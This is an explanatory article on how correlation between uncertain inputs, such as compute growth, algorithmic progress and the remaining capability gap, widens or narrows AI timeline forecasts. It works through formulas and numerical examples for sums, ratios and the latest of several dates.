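# Dependence and Correlation Among Inputs in AI Forecasting Models

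## What it means for a model's inputs to be dependent

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, how quickly they will improve after that, or how likely they are to cause serious harm. Many come from a model, which is a formula or computer program that combines several uncertain quantities, called inputs or parameters, into one result. A typical input is the yearly growth of the computing power that companies use to train AI systems. Two inputs are dependent if learning the value of one would change what a forecaster expects of the other.

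Dependent inputs are easy to find in AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for forecasting AI that can do most economically valuable work. One influential family of models projects from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computing capacity used for training. These inputs are dependent because investment pays for hardware and hardware supplies the training capacity. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the core assumptions of such models and publish sensitivity analyses. One of those assumptions is how a model combines its inputs, which modellers often leave unstated.

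### A small forecasting model

A very small model is enough to show the problem. Suppose an AI milestone will arrive once effective compute reaches a certain level. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so that a better algorithm counts as if it were extra hardware. Let G be the remaining gap, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and let g be the yearly growth, in orders of magnitude per year. If growth stays constant, the number of years until the milestone is

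T = G / g.

A gap of 6 orders of magnitude means effective compute must still grow a millionfold. If it grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 5.6, it will reach the milestone in eight years.

Nobody knows G or g exactly, so the forecaster describes each with a probability distribution and usually combines the two into a distribution for T by Monte Carlo simulation. Oracle's *About Monte Carlo Simulation and Simulation Accuracy* describes a loop in which the software draws a random number for every input, recalculates the model, and stores the result. One pass might draw a gap of 5 and growth of 0.8, which gives 6.25 years, and the next might draw 7.2 and 0.6, which gives 12. Guesstimate, a web tool for rough estimates, takes 5,000 samples for each uncertain expression, according to its documentation, *Monte Carlo Simulations*. If 1,000 of 5,000 results fall below six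 years, the forecast gives a 20% chance that the milestone will arrive within six years.

A simulation only approximates the output distribution that the forecaster's assumptions imply, and its random numbers add no information about the future. In its international guide, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) divides the work into formulation, propagation and summarizing. In formulation, the analyst chooses the model and the distributions for its inputs, and these choices mathematically fix the distribution of the output. Raising the number of samples from 5,000 to 5 million therefore brings the answer closer to what those choices imply, but does not correct a bad assumption about how the inputs relate.

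### Separate draws as an assumption

An input's marginal distribution is the distribution of that input alone. The joint distribution of several inputs gives the probability of every combination of their values, so it also shows how they vary together. The joint distribution determines the marginals, but not the reverse.

This is easier to see if each input in the example has only two possible values. The gap is either 4 or 8 orders of magnitude, and growth is either 0.5 or 1 a year, with both values of each input equally likely. The following table shows three joint distributions with these marginals.

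| Combination | Result | Separate draws | Large gap comes with fast growth | Large gap comes with slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 4, growth 0.5 | 8 years | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Gap 4, growth 1 | 4 years | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Gap 8, growth 0.5 | 16 years | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Gap 8, growth 1 | 8 years | 25% | 50% | 0% |

A forecaster who has stated only the two marginals has not chosen among these columns, whose forecasts range from a certain eight years to an even split between four and sixteen. Other columns are possible too, since the first row could take any probability from 0% to 50%, with the other three rows adjusting to keep the marginals intact. Drawing each input separately sets that probability at exactly 25%, which needs as much justification as any other value in the range.

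*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a review for Sandia National Laboratories, gives a similar example with two events of probability 0.29 and 0.22. The chance that both happen can be anywhere from 0 to 0.22. The events are independent only if that chance is 0.0638, the product of the two probabilities.

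Modelers nonetheless usually draw each input separately, partly because software does so by default. Oracle's *Specifying Correlations Between Assumptions*, a manual page for the spreadsheet tool Crystal Ball, explains that the program generates random numbers for each input without regard to the others unless the user enters a correlation. *Correlations*, a documentation page for a Python Monte Carlo package, says that the package also makes samples as uncorrelated and independent as it can by default. The default is easy to change. According to Oracle's *How to Correlate Dependent Assumptions* (2007), Crystal Ball keeps the values it has drawn for each input and rearranges them to produce the correlation the user wants, so each input's marginal distribution stays the same.

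The larger obstacle is knowing what to enter. A forecaster can ask an expert how fast effective compute will grow and get an answer in familiar units. It is much harder to ask how the expert's view of growth would change if the gap turned out to be large, and there are many more questions of this kind because ten inputs have ten marginals but 45 pairs. Ferson and colleagues observe that risk analysts usually specify the marginals first and the dependence second, with far less attention to the dependence. They list several reasons analysts assume independence even where they know it is false, including mathematical convenience, laziness, the preliminary nature of an analysis, a lack of workable alternatives and the mistaken belief that dependence matters little. Ferson and colleagues accept the independence assumption only where reliable evidence or a compelling argument supports it.

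*Handling Input Correlations in Pharmacoeconomic Models*, a review of methods for models that weigh the costs and benefits of medicines, found that analysts in that field also rarely account for correlations, although several guidelines recommend it. The metrology committee, JCGM, is stricter than common practice and tells analysts to assign a joint distribution to any inputs that are not independent. They do this in the formulation stage, before running any simulation.

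### Independence and correlation

Independence has an exact definition. Write F(x) for the probability that input X is at most x, G(y) for the probability that input Y is at most y, and H(x, y) for the probability that both hold. X and Y are independent if

H(x, y) = F(x) × G(y) for all values x and y.

Ferson and colleagues also list an equivalent condition, that the distribution of X stays the same whatever value Y takes. In the small model, if the gap and growth are independent, a forecaster who learned the true gap would not change the distribution for growth.

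Inputs can be dependent in infinitely many ways, and a correlation summarizes the dependence as one number between -1 and 1. Three kinds of correlation are common.

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of two inputs divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average product of the inputs' deviations from their means. The correlation measures straight-line association, and it is 1 or -1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line.

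Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. The analyst replaces the smallest value of each input with 1, the next with 2 and so on. Tied values each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise have had, as Vose Software's *Rank Order Correlation Coefficient* explains. Without ties, the coefficient equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of observations and d is the difference between an observation's two ranks.

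Kendall's correlation compares observations two at a time. A pair of observations agrees if the one with the higher X also has the higher Y, and disagrees if it has the lower Y. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs.

Five illustrative draws from the small model show how the measures differ. The gaps are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 orders of magnitude, and the corresponding growth rates are 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 a year. The ranks differ only in the first two draws, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and Spearman's correlation is 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs agree and one disagrees, so Kendall's correlation is 0.8. The same gaps written as plain multiples range from a thousand to ten million.

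| Measure | Gap in orders of magnitude | Gap as a plain multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Spearman | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kendall | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Pearson's correlation falls because the largest multiple is much larger than the others and the points no longer lie near a line. The two rank correlations depend only on order, which the change of units does not affect. This is useful in AI forecasting, where one modeller may work with raw quantities and another with their logarithms. Rank correlations also suit simulation software, which must relate inputs whose distributions have quite different shapes. Oracle says Crystal Ball uses Spearman's measure for this purpose.

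Independent inputs have zero correlation, provided that the correlation exists, but zero correlation does not imply independence. Suppose that the gap is 4, 6 or 8 with equal probability, and that growth is 1 when the gap is 6 and 0.5 when it is 4 or 8. The gap then determines growth exactly, which is the strongest dependence possible. Yet all three correlations are zero, because the rise in growth between a gap of 4 and a gap of 6 cancels the fall between 6 and 8.

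Ferson and colleagues built a larger example from two inputs, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. They arranged the pairs in ten different patterns, all with a correlation of zero or very near it, and added the two numbers. Depending on the pattern, the smallest possible sum ranged from 2 to 14, and the chance of a sum below 14 ranged from zero to almost 30%. They calculated that, across all possible uncorrelated patterns, this chance could be as high as 40%. Few pairs of inputs in AI forecasts are likely to follow such contrived patterns, and a rank correlation will usually detect when two inputs simply rise or fall together. Still, a correlation of zero is not enough to justify sampling two inputs independently, and a correlation of 0.5 does not specify which values occur together. A full description requires the joint distribution, or the marginal distributions together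 with a copula, the function that joins them.

### Dependence in the world and dependence in beliefs

Project NPV's *Correlating Risk Model Inputs*, a guide to modelling project risk, gives two reasons why inputs may be related. One input may affect the other, or a common factor may affect both. In AI, investment is one such factor. A company that raises more money can buy more chips and hire more researchers, so growth in hardware and progress in algorithms tend to speed up and slow down together. Similarly, a single fire or flood can disable several components of a machine at once. Dependence of this kind would exist even if nobody made forecasts.

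A second kind of dependence comes from what the forecaster does not know. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide for nuclear power plants from the electricity industry's research institute, calls this "state-of-knowledge correlation". Analysts typically estimate the failure rate of one pump from experience with all similar pumps. If that estimate is too low, it is too low for every such pump in the model. EPRI therefore instructs analysts to draw the failure rate once in each pass of the simulation and use that value for all those pumps.

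Suppose the true failure rate is either 1% or 3%, with equal probability, and two pumps fail independently once the rate is given. Each pump then has a 2% chance of failing. If the rate is drawn separately for each pump, the chance that both fail is 2% × 2%, or 0.04%. If one draw applies to both, the chance is the average of 0.01% and 0.09%, or 0.05%. Neither pump affects the other in either calculation, so the extra 0.01 percentage points come entirely from the analyst's uncertainty about a rate that applies to both. Better information reduces that uncertainty, and EPRI notes that the effect decreases as plants collect separate data on pumps in different uses.

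Forecasting software can make it unclear whether two uses of an uncertain quantity share the same draw. *Folk Wisdom*, a set of notes on tools for writing estimates as code, gives an example in which *a* is uncertain, *b* is 2*a*, and the program computes *b*/*a*. The result is exactly 2 if the program uses the same draw of *a* both times, and a spread of values if it makes a new draw each time. According to the notes, users of the languages Squiggle and squigglepy cannot tell from the code which will happen. A modeller who uses one uncertain growth rate in two places should check whether both uses share a draw.

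The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1990) made the general argument in *Probability Theory as Logic* that "physical dependence and logical dependence are very different things". He considered events that occur at random at a constant average rate. If an observer knows the rate, the count in the first hour does not help predict the count in the second. When the rate is unknown, a high first count is evidence of a high rate, and therefore of a high second count, even though the first hour's events do not affect the second's. Inference can also run backward in time. Someone who learns that ten events occurred across the two hours should expect that about five occurred in the first, although nothing in the second hour could have caused them.

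The same effect can occur in the gap-and-growth model. A forecaster might place the milestone at a fixed level of effective compute but be unsure how much of past progress came from better algorithms. If algorithms contributed more than the forecaster supposes, today's systems are already higher on the scale, so the gap is smaller, and growth along the scale is probably faster. The same unknown fact therefore affects the estimates of both inputs, even though the size of today's gap does not drive future growth. A forecaster who looked only for a causal link between G and g would find none and wrongly draw them separately.

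For a forecast, the relevant dependence is between beliefs about the inputs. The milestone will arrive only once, so the forecaster cannot take frequencies from a population of futures. The distribution for T expresses a degree of belief, which is how JCGM defines the distributions in its guide, and the joint distribution that produces it must do the same. The definition of independence gives a practical test. If the forecaster would revise the distribution for growth after learning the true gap from a reliable source, the two inputs need a joint distribution, whatever the reason for the revision.

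Beliefs about the world's own connections are part of that joint distribution. Let K stand for the fixed facts that the forecaster does not know, such as the true failure rate of the pumps or the past contribution of algorithms. A standard identity then splits the covariance of two inputs in two:

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | K)] + Cov(E[X | K], E[Y | K]).

E denotes an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the dependence that would remain if the forecaster knew the facts, averaged over what they might be. It would include the effect of a flood that could disable both pumps. The second term is the dependence that comes from not knowing the facts, and only this term contributes in the example of the two failure rates.

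By the same reasoning, a correlation in past data can also overstate how dependent the inputs are in a forecast. Chips and research staff may have grown together for years because investment drove both. But if a forecaster knew how investment would change over the next decade, investment would add no dependence to the forecast, even if it still strongly affected both inputs, because the forecaster would have no uncertainty about it.

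## Working out whether correlation widens or narrows the forecast

Sampling dependent inputs as if they were independent can make a forecast's range too wide or too narrow. The direction of the error depends on the sign of the correlation and on whether the model adds the inputs, multiplies them, divides one by another or takes the latest of several event dates. A forecaster can use a few simple formulas to work out the direction of the error, and often its size, before running a simulation.

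### Sums and differences

Suppose that a model adds two inputs, X and Y, with standard deviations s_X and s_Y and Pearson correlation r. If X lies x above its mean and Y lies y above its mean, the sum lies x + y above its own mean. The variance is the average squared deviation, and (x + y)² equals x² + y² + 2xy. Averaging the three terms gives

Var(X + Y) = s_X² + s_Y² + 2·r·s_X·s_Y.

The last term is twice the covariance. With a positive correlation, high values of X tend to come with high values of Y, so their deviations add up and the sum varies more. With a negative correlation, the deviations tend to cancel, so the sum varies less.

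A sum of n inputs has one covariance term for each of its n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every input has standard deviation s and every pair has correlation r, then

Var(sum) = n·s² + n·(n − 1)·r·s² = n·s²·(1 + (n − 1)·r).

Separate draws give a variance of only n·s², so the correct standard deviation is larger by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)·r). At a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.14 for two inputs and 1.92 for ten. Even weak correlations add up, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of inputs. With twenty inputs and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum is 1.7 times what separate draws would give.

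Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb about when an analyst could safely ignore small correlations. Ferson and colleagues object that risk analysts have applied the result too broadly. In their reading, it applies to estimates of the mean, while risk analysts usually care more about the tails.

Druker (2010), in *JCL in a Nutshell*, a presentation on cost and schedule risk, gives the example of a satellite with five components, each with an expected cost of $80,000 and a standard deviation of 30% of that cost. With no correlation, the total cost has a mean of $400,000 and a standard deviation of 13% of the mean. At a correlation of 0.3, the mean is unchanged but the standard deviation rises to 19% of it.

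The formula also shows why a more detailed model can look more certain than it should. If a forecaster splits a total into n equal parts, each with a standard deviation of 30%, the relative spread of the total is 30% × √((1 + (n − 1)·r)/n). With no correlation, this shrinks towards zero as n grows, but with a correlation of 0.3 it never falls below about 16%. Bob Prieto warns in the National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* (2021) that subdividing costs into too many pieces gives a false sense of security. A forecast that divides the path to an AI milestone into twenty steps and samples each independently has the same weakness.

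Strong negative correlation cannot offset this in a sum of many inputs. Variance cannot be negative, so if every pair of n inputs has the same correlation, that correlation cannot be below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten inputs.

For a difference, the covariance term changes sign:

Var(X − Y) = s_X² + s_Y² − 2·r·s_X·s_Y.

Positive correlation narrows the forecast when the result is a difference between two inputs. One example is the length of takeoff, the period between the date AI automates AI research and the date it far exceeds human ability. Suppose a forecaster gives each date a standard deviation of five years. If the dates are independent, the length of takeoff has a standard deviation of 7.1 years, and many draws will put the second date before the first. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation is only 2.2 years. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure how long takeoff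 will last while being very unsure when it will happen.

### Products and ratios

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a product follows the same rule as a sum on a logarithmic scale:

Var(log XY) = Var(log X) + Var(log Y) + 2·Cov(log X, log Y).

Positive correlation between inputs widens the forecast when the inputs are multiplied together. Such products are common in AI forecasting because effective compute is spending times computing power per dollar times algorithmic efficiency.

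Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies two lognormal inputs (inputs whose logarithms are normally distributed). One has a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, and the other has a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. The median product is 10. The chance that the product exceeds 14 is 6.5% if the inputs are independent, about twice that if they have a strong positive dependence, and almost zero if they have a strong negative one. Ferson calculates that the chance could be as high as 25% under some pattern of dependence. The variance formula gives only about 13% for a perfect correlation between the logarithms, but the chance can be higher because the variance does not determine the shape of the tails.

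The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the covariance term is again subtracted. Positive correlation between the numerator and the denominator therefore narrows the ratio's distribution, and negative correlation widens it.

### The gap-and-growth forecast

The small timeline model from the previous section, T = G / g, divides the remaining gap by yearly growth. We assume both are lognormal. The gap has a median of 8 orders of magnitude, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts the middle 80% between about 4.8 and 13.4. Growth has a median of 1 order of magnitude a year and a log standard deviation of 0.3, which puts the middle 80% between about 0.7 and 1.5.

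The logarithm of T is then normal. Its median corresponds to eight years, and its variance is

0.4² + 0.3² − 2·r·0.4·0.3 = 0.25 − 0.24·r,

where r is the correlation between the two logarithms. At zero correlation the log standard deviation is 0.5. The 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the median, so its ends are 8 divided by 1.9 and 8 multiplied by 1.9.

| Correlation | Log standard deviation | 80% interval | Within 5 years | More than 20 years | Median | Mean |
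|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 3.7 to 17.4 years | 22% | 6.6% | 8 years | 9.6 years |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.2 to 15.2 years | 17% | 3.3% | 8 years | 9.1 years |
| +0.5 | 0.36 | 5.0 to 12.7 years | 10% | 0.6% | 8 years | 8.5 years |

The forecaster's opinion of each input is the same in all three rows. Yet the chance of arrival within five years more than doubles from the bottom row to the top, and the chance of waiting more than twenty years rises about twelvefold. The median does not change, so a reader who compared only medians would see no difference.

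The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative, and the same unknown fact can produce either sign. If the milestone is a fixed level of effective compute, uncertainty about how much algorithms contributed to past progress makes the correlation negative, as in the previous section's example, and widens the forecast.

Now suppose the forecaster sets the gap by comparison with the past, judging that the milestone is as far beyond today's systems as today's systems are beyond those of five years ago. If algorithms contributed more than expected, effective compute rose further in those five years, so the gap and the growth rate are both larger, and their correlation is positive. Because both change in the same proportion, the gap divided by the growth rate remains five years however much algorithms contributed. Drawing the two separately would add uncertainty that the forecaster's argument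 had removed.

### The latest of several dates

Some milestones need more than one thing to happen. Suppose that an AI system able to run a research project needs both enough computing power and a method for learning from work that lasts months. If the two become available on dates A and B, the milestone arrives on the later date. The later of two dates is their average plus half the distance between them:

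max(A, B) = (A + B)/2 + |A − B|/2.

Correlation does not affect the mean of the first part, but positive correlation shrinks the second, because the dates lie closer together. If both dates are jointly normal with the same mean and the same standard deviation s, the difference has a standard deviation of s·√(2(1 − r)). The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half of that gives the expected delay beyond the mean of either date:

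Expected delay = s·√((1 − r)/π) ≈ 0.564·s·√(1 − r).

If each date has a mean of eight years from now and a standard deviation of three years, correlation changes the forecast as follows.

| Correlation | Expected later date | Standard deviation | Both within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.2 years | 2.8 years | 6% |
| 1 | 8.0 years | 3.0 years | 16% |

Positive correlation brings the expected date forward and widens the distribution. Both effects raise the chance of arrival within five years, which is more than six times as high in the last row as in the first.

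Project planners call this delay "merge bias". Druker illustrates it with two friends who drive separately to a restaurant, each with an even chance of arriving on time for their reservation. If their journeys are independent, the probability that both arrive on time is 25%. It rises to 33% at a correlation of 0.5, which might come from shared traffic and weather, and to 50% if they take the same car instead. Across these three cases, the average time until both have arrived falls from 35 minutes to 34 and then to 30.

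The delay grows with more dates. According to *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum*, the latest of three independent normal dates with the same mean and standard deviation s falls on average 3s/(2√π), or about 0.85s, after the mean. The same adjustment for correlation applies. When every pair has the same positive correlation r, the analyst can write each date as a shared part plus an individual part with standard deviation s·√(1 − r). The shared part moves all the dates together, so only the individual parts create a delay, and the delay is multiplied by √(1 − r).

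Druker's simulations agree with this. Five satellite components are built in parallel, each taking 100 days on average with a standard deviation of 30 days. If their durations are independent, the chance that all five finish by day 100 is one half to the fifth power, or 3%, and the median finish is day 134. At a correlation of 0.3, the average finish is day 129. The formula also gives day 129, compared with day 135 without correlation.

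The dates need not have equal means. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published formulas for any two jointly normal variables. *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) restates the one for the mean, which simplifies to

E[max] = m_A·Φ(k) + m_B·Φ(−k) + a·φ(k).

Here m_A and m_B are the means of A and B, a is the standard deviation of A − B, and k is (m_A − m_B)/a. The functions φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. If the means are 8 and 12 years and both standard deviations are 3, the expected later date is 12.4 years at zero correlation and 12.1 at a correlation of 0.5. Correlation has little effect here because B is usually the later date. It matters most when several requirements could plausibly be the last to arrive.

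Correlation has the opposite effect on the earliest of several dates. If either of two technical routes would be enough, positive correlation makes the expected date later, because failure on one route makes failure on the other more likely. With the means and standard deviations in the table, the chance that at least one date falls within five years drops from 29% at zero correlation to 16% at a correlation of 1.

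### What happens to the centre

The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, however the terms depend on each other, so guidance on project costs treats correlation as affecting only the spread.

The mean of a product does move, since

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, give an example from NASA's risk models. An accident occurs only if two components both fail, and each has an uncertain failure probability with a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.016. If the analyst draws the two probabilities separately, the average chance of a double failure is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.010. If the analyst uses one draw for both because the components are the same kind, the average is 0.010 + 0.016, or 0.026. The two pumps in the previous section show the same effect, but it is much larger here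 because the failure rate is more uncertain. The effect is directly relevant to AI risk estimates that multiply a chain of uncertain probabilities.

Collier and Reistle note that even with independent inputs, the mean of a ratio exceeds the ratio of the means. For two lognormal inputs with the mean and variance just given, the ratio of the means is 1 but the mean ratio is 2.6, because an occasional very small denominator produces a very large result. Correlated inputs need not follow this pattern, although Collier and Reistle state that the mean of the ratio is always larger. In the gap-and-growth model, the ratio of the means is 8.3 years, while the mean of T is 9.1 years at zero correlation, 8.3 at a correlation of 0.75, and 8.0 at a correlation of 1.

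For lognormal inputs like those in the gap-and-growth model, correlation does not change the median of a product or ratio, but it can change the median of a sum. For example, it can change the median total time to reach a milestone through two sequential stages, each with a lognormal duration whose median is one year and whose log standard deviation is 1. The timelines model published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, similarly adds up the times needed to close several gaps in ability.

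| Correlation between the logarithms | Mean total | Median total | Total under 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 years | 2.4 years | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 18% |
| 1 | 3.3 years | 2.0 years | 24% |

Each of the two stages has a small chance of taking very long, and one long stage is enough to make the total long. When the stages are correlated, their long delays fall in the same draws more often than when they are independent, which leaves more draws in which both stages are short. The median total therefore moves earlier, while the mean stays the same because the longest totals become longer. In a model of this kind, correlation can shift the median arrival date as well as change the width of the range.

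### A rule for the sign

For most models, a forecaster can predict how correlation affects the forecast's spread without deriving a formula. The forecaster notes whether raising each input would bring the milestone nearer or push it further away, then compares the answers for each correlated pair.

| Effect of raising each input | Positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both bring the milestone nearer, or both push it away | Wider | Narrower |
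| One brings it nearer and the other pushes it away | Narrower | Wider |

In the gap-and-growth model, a larger gap delays the milestone and faster growth brings it sooner. The second row therefore applies, and a positive correlation between the gap and growth narrows the forecast. Growth in spending and growth in algorithmic efficiency both bring the milestone sooner, so a positive correlation between them widens the forecast.

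When a model has many inputs, the pairs may pull in different directions, and the forecaster has to add them up. Let a_i be the change in the result when input i rises by one standard deviation, with a minus sign if the date comes nearer. For a model that multiplies or divides its inputs, use the change in the logarithm of the result. Then, approximately,

Var(result) = Σ a_i² + 2·Σ r_ij·a_i·a_j,

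where the second sum runs over all pairs. Suppose that one standard deviation of the gap changes the logarithm of the waiting time by +0.4, hardware growth by −0.2 and algorithmic growth by −0.25. Separate draws give a variance of 0.2625, or a log standard deviation of 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 between the two kinds of growth adds 0.05 to the variance. A correlation of −0.3 between the gap and algorithmic growth adds 0.06. If companies would buy hardware faster when the gap was large, a correlation of 0.3 between those inputs would subtract 0.048. The total is 0.3245, and the log standard deviation becomes 0.57. Each term depends on the size of both effects as well as the correlation, so pairs of influential, uncertain inputs deserve most of the forecaster's attention.

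The formula is exact for sums and, on the logarithmic scale, for products and ratios of lognormal inputs. In other cases it is an approximation that works best when the uncertainties are modest. It can fail if increasing an input brings the milestone nearer over part of the input's range and delays it over the rest. The formula also doesn't cover the centre of the forecast, so when forecasting the latest of several dates, the forecaster must also work out the shift in the mean.

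A wider forecast puts more probability on very early and very late arrival and less on the dates in between. When the correlation in the gap-and-growth model goes from 0 to −0.5, the chance of arrival within five years rises from 17% to 22%, the chance within eight years stays at 50%, and the chance within fifteen years falls from 90% to 85%. Henke (2021), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, describes the same pattern in cost estimates, where a wrong correlation generally causes larger errors further from the 50% level. A wrong assumption about dependence therefore most affects forecasts of very early or very late AI.

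### Whether ignoring correlation always understates uncertainty

Writers on project risk often assume that ignoring correlation always makes a forecast too narrow. Prieto, for example, writes in the National Academy of Construction overview that ignoring dependency among cost components leads forecasters to underestimate the variance of total cost. This is usually right for total costs, because every component raises the total and the causes of correlation that Prieto lists, such as wages, material prices and shared management, tend to make components expensive together.

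The same reasoning applies to parts of AI forecasts. Investment speeds up both hardware purchases and research on algorithms, and both kinds of growth bring a milestone nearer. A model that samples the two growth rates independently will give too narrow a range for total growth and, other things being equal, for the date of the milestone.

But this is not always true. In the formula above, separate draws understate the variance only if the sum of the terms r_ij·a_i·a_j is positive, and they overstate it if the sum is negative. Ferson and colleagues also warn that an unjustified assumption of independence can make the dispersion too large or too small.

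Annis (2003), in *Probabilistic Life Prediction Isn't as Easy as It Looks*, found a striking case of overstatement using real data. In the 1970s Dennis Virkler had repeatedly loaded 68 nearly identical aluminium specimens and recorded how many cycles it took for a crack to reach each of 164 lengths. Engineers commonly describe crack growth with the Paris equation, which relates the growth per cycle to the stress at the crack as a straight line on logarithmic scales. Annis fitted this line to each specimen, which gave 68 intercepts and 68 slopes. He then simulated the lifetimes of new specimens by drawing an intercept and a slope separately from their distributions.

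On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the simulated lifetimes was 7.1 times that of the lifetimes calculated from the 68 fitted lines. This error would have had severe consequences for a safety decision, because the simulated chance of failure before about 207,000 cycles was about 33%, compared with 0.1% based on the scatter of the actual specimens. When Annis drew the intercept and slope from their joint distribution instead, the error in the standard deviation fell to about 1%.

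The sign rule explains the result. A higher intercept and a steeper slope both make cracks grow faster, but a line with a steeper slope needs a lower intercept to pass through the same data. The correlation was therefore negative, at −0.98, and the two variations almost cancelled. Varying only the intercept gave a standard deviation of 0.141 in the logarithm of the lifetime, and varying only the slope gave 0.149. From these, the variance formula gives a combined standard deviation of 0.205 if the two are independent and about 0.03 if their correlation is −0.98, close to the 0.198 and 0.028 that Annis obtained by simulation.

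Some simple repairs did not work. Fixing one of the two parameters at its average still left the scatter more than five times too large. Making the intercept an exact linear function of the slope cut the scatter to about half the correct value, because it removed the small variation that did not cancel. When two large effects nearly offset each other, the result is very sensitive to the correlation between them. Changing the correlation from −0.98 to −0.95 would raise the standard deviation given by the formula by more than half, to 0.046. An AI forecast that divides a gap by a closely related growth rate can have the same sensitivity.

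Estimates taken from the same trend line are also correlated, but this correlation can widen the forecast rather than narrow it. Suppose a forecaster fits a line through past effective compute, takes today's level from the end of the line and uses the slope as the growth rate. If the line is too steep, it will tend to be too high at its recent end. The estimated gap will then be too small and the estimated growth too fast, and both errors bring the forecast date nearer. Drawing the gap and the growth rate separately therefore understates the uncertainty.

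Correlation in the underlying data can also affect the estimates before a forecaster combines them. *Effect of correlated observation error on parameters, predictions, and uncertainty* (2013) examines this for models calibrated to measurements. It uses a simple case with one parameter and two observations to show that leaving out correlations between measurement errors can either increase or decrease the parameter's estimated variance. The range entered for a single growth rate may therefore already be too wide or too narrow before the forecaster considers its correlation with other inputs.

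## Finding which inputs depend on one another

A forecaster has to know which inputs are related before using the sign rule and the variance formula. A model with six inputs has 15 pairs and a model with twenty has 190, so it is easier to look for causes of dependence than to judge every pair from scratch. Two inputs can be dependent because they have a common cause, one affects the other, the forecaster estimated both from the same data, both are parts of a limited total, or both rest on one person's judgment. The forecaster can check for each of these causes with the following procedure.

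1. Write down each input's exact definition, the period it covers and where the number came from, including any formula behind it.
2. Draw an arrow to each input from whatever drives it, including drivers outside the model. Mark two inputs if a chain of arrows leads from one to the other, or from one driver to both.
3. Compare the sources. Mark two inputs if their estimates share data or if one estimate went into calculating the other.
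4. Mark inputs that must add up to a known quantity or fit within one.
5. Mark inputs that rest on the same opinion or assumption.
6. For each marked pair, suppose that the first input turns out higher than expected, and decide whether to raise or lower the estimate of the second. Record the sign and the reason. If two reasons conflict, record both.

### Common causes and direct links

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI that helps with AI research could make progress accelerate without outside help. Its diagrams show many of the dependencies among inputs to AI progress. Research staff, AI capabilities and compute for experiments all lead to better algorithms. Algorithms, training compute and data lead to capabilities. Capabilities raise economic output, or a single company's revenue, which pays for more compute of every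 kind.

Revenue and investment are therefore a common cause of training compute and experiments. The diagrams have no arrow from money to research staff, but a forecaster should add one. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) consider it plausible that hiring would slow along with compute, because the same investment process drives both. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

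Spending on compute closely follows revenue, as Anthropic's recent growth shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April the company signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, and by the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If revenue fell short of expectations, compute purchases, experiments and hiring would probably all slow together, so these inputs are positively correlated.

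The amount of compute a dollar buys can change, however. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and found that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May. When supply is this short, part of any surge in spending raises prices, so growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar can be negatively correlated for a year or two. Electricity supply is another common cause, since a shortage would hold back several companies' data centres at once.

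Compute for experiments also directly affects algorithmic progress, because researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A forecaster who learned that compute would grow faster than expected should therefore expect faster algorithmic progress.

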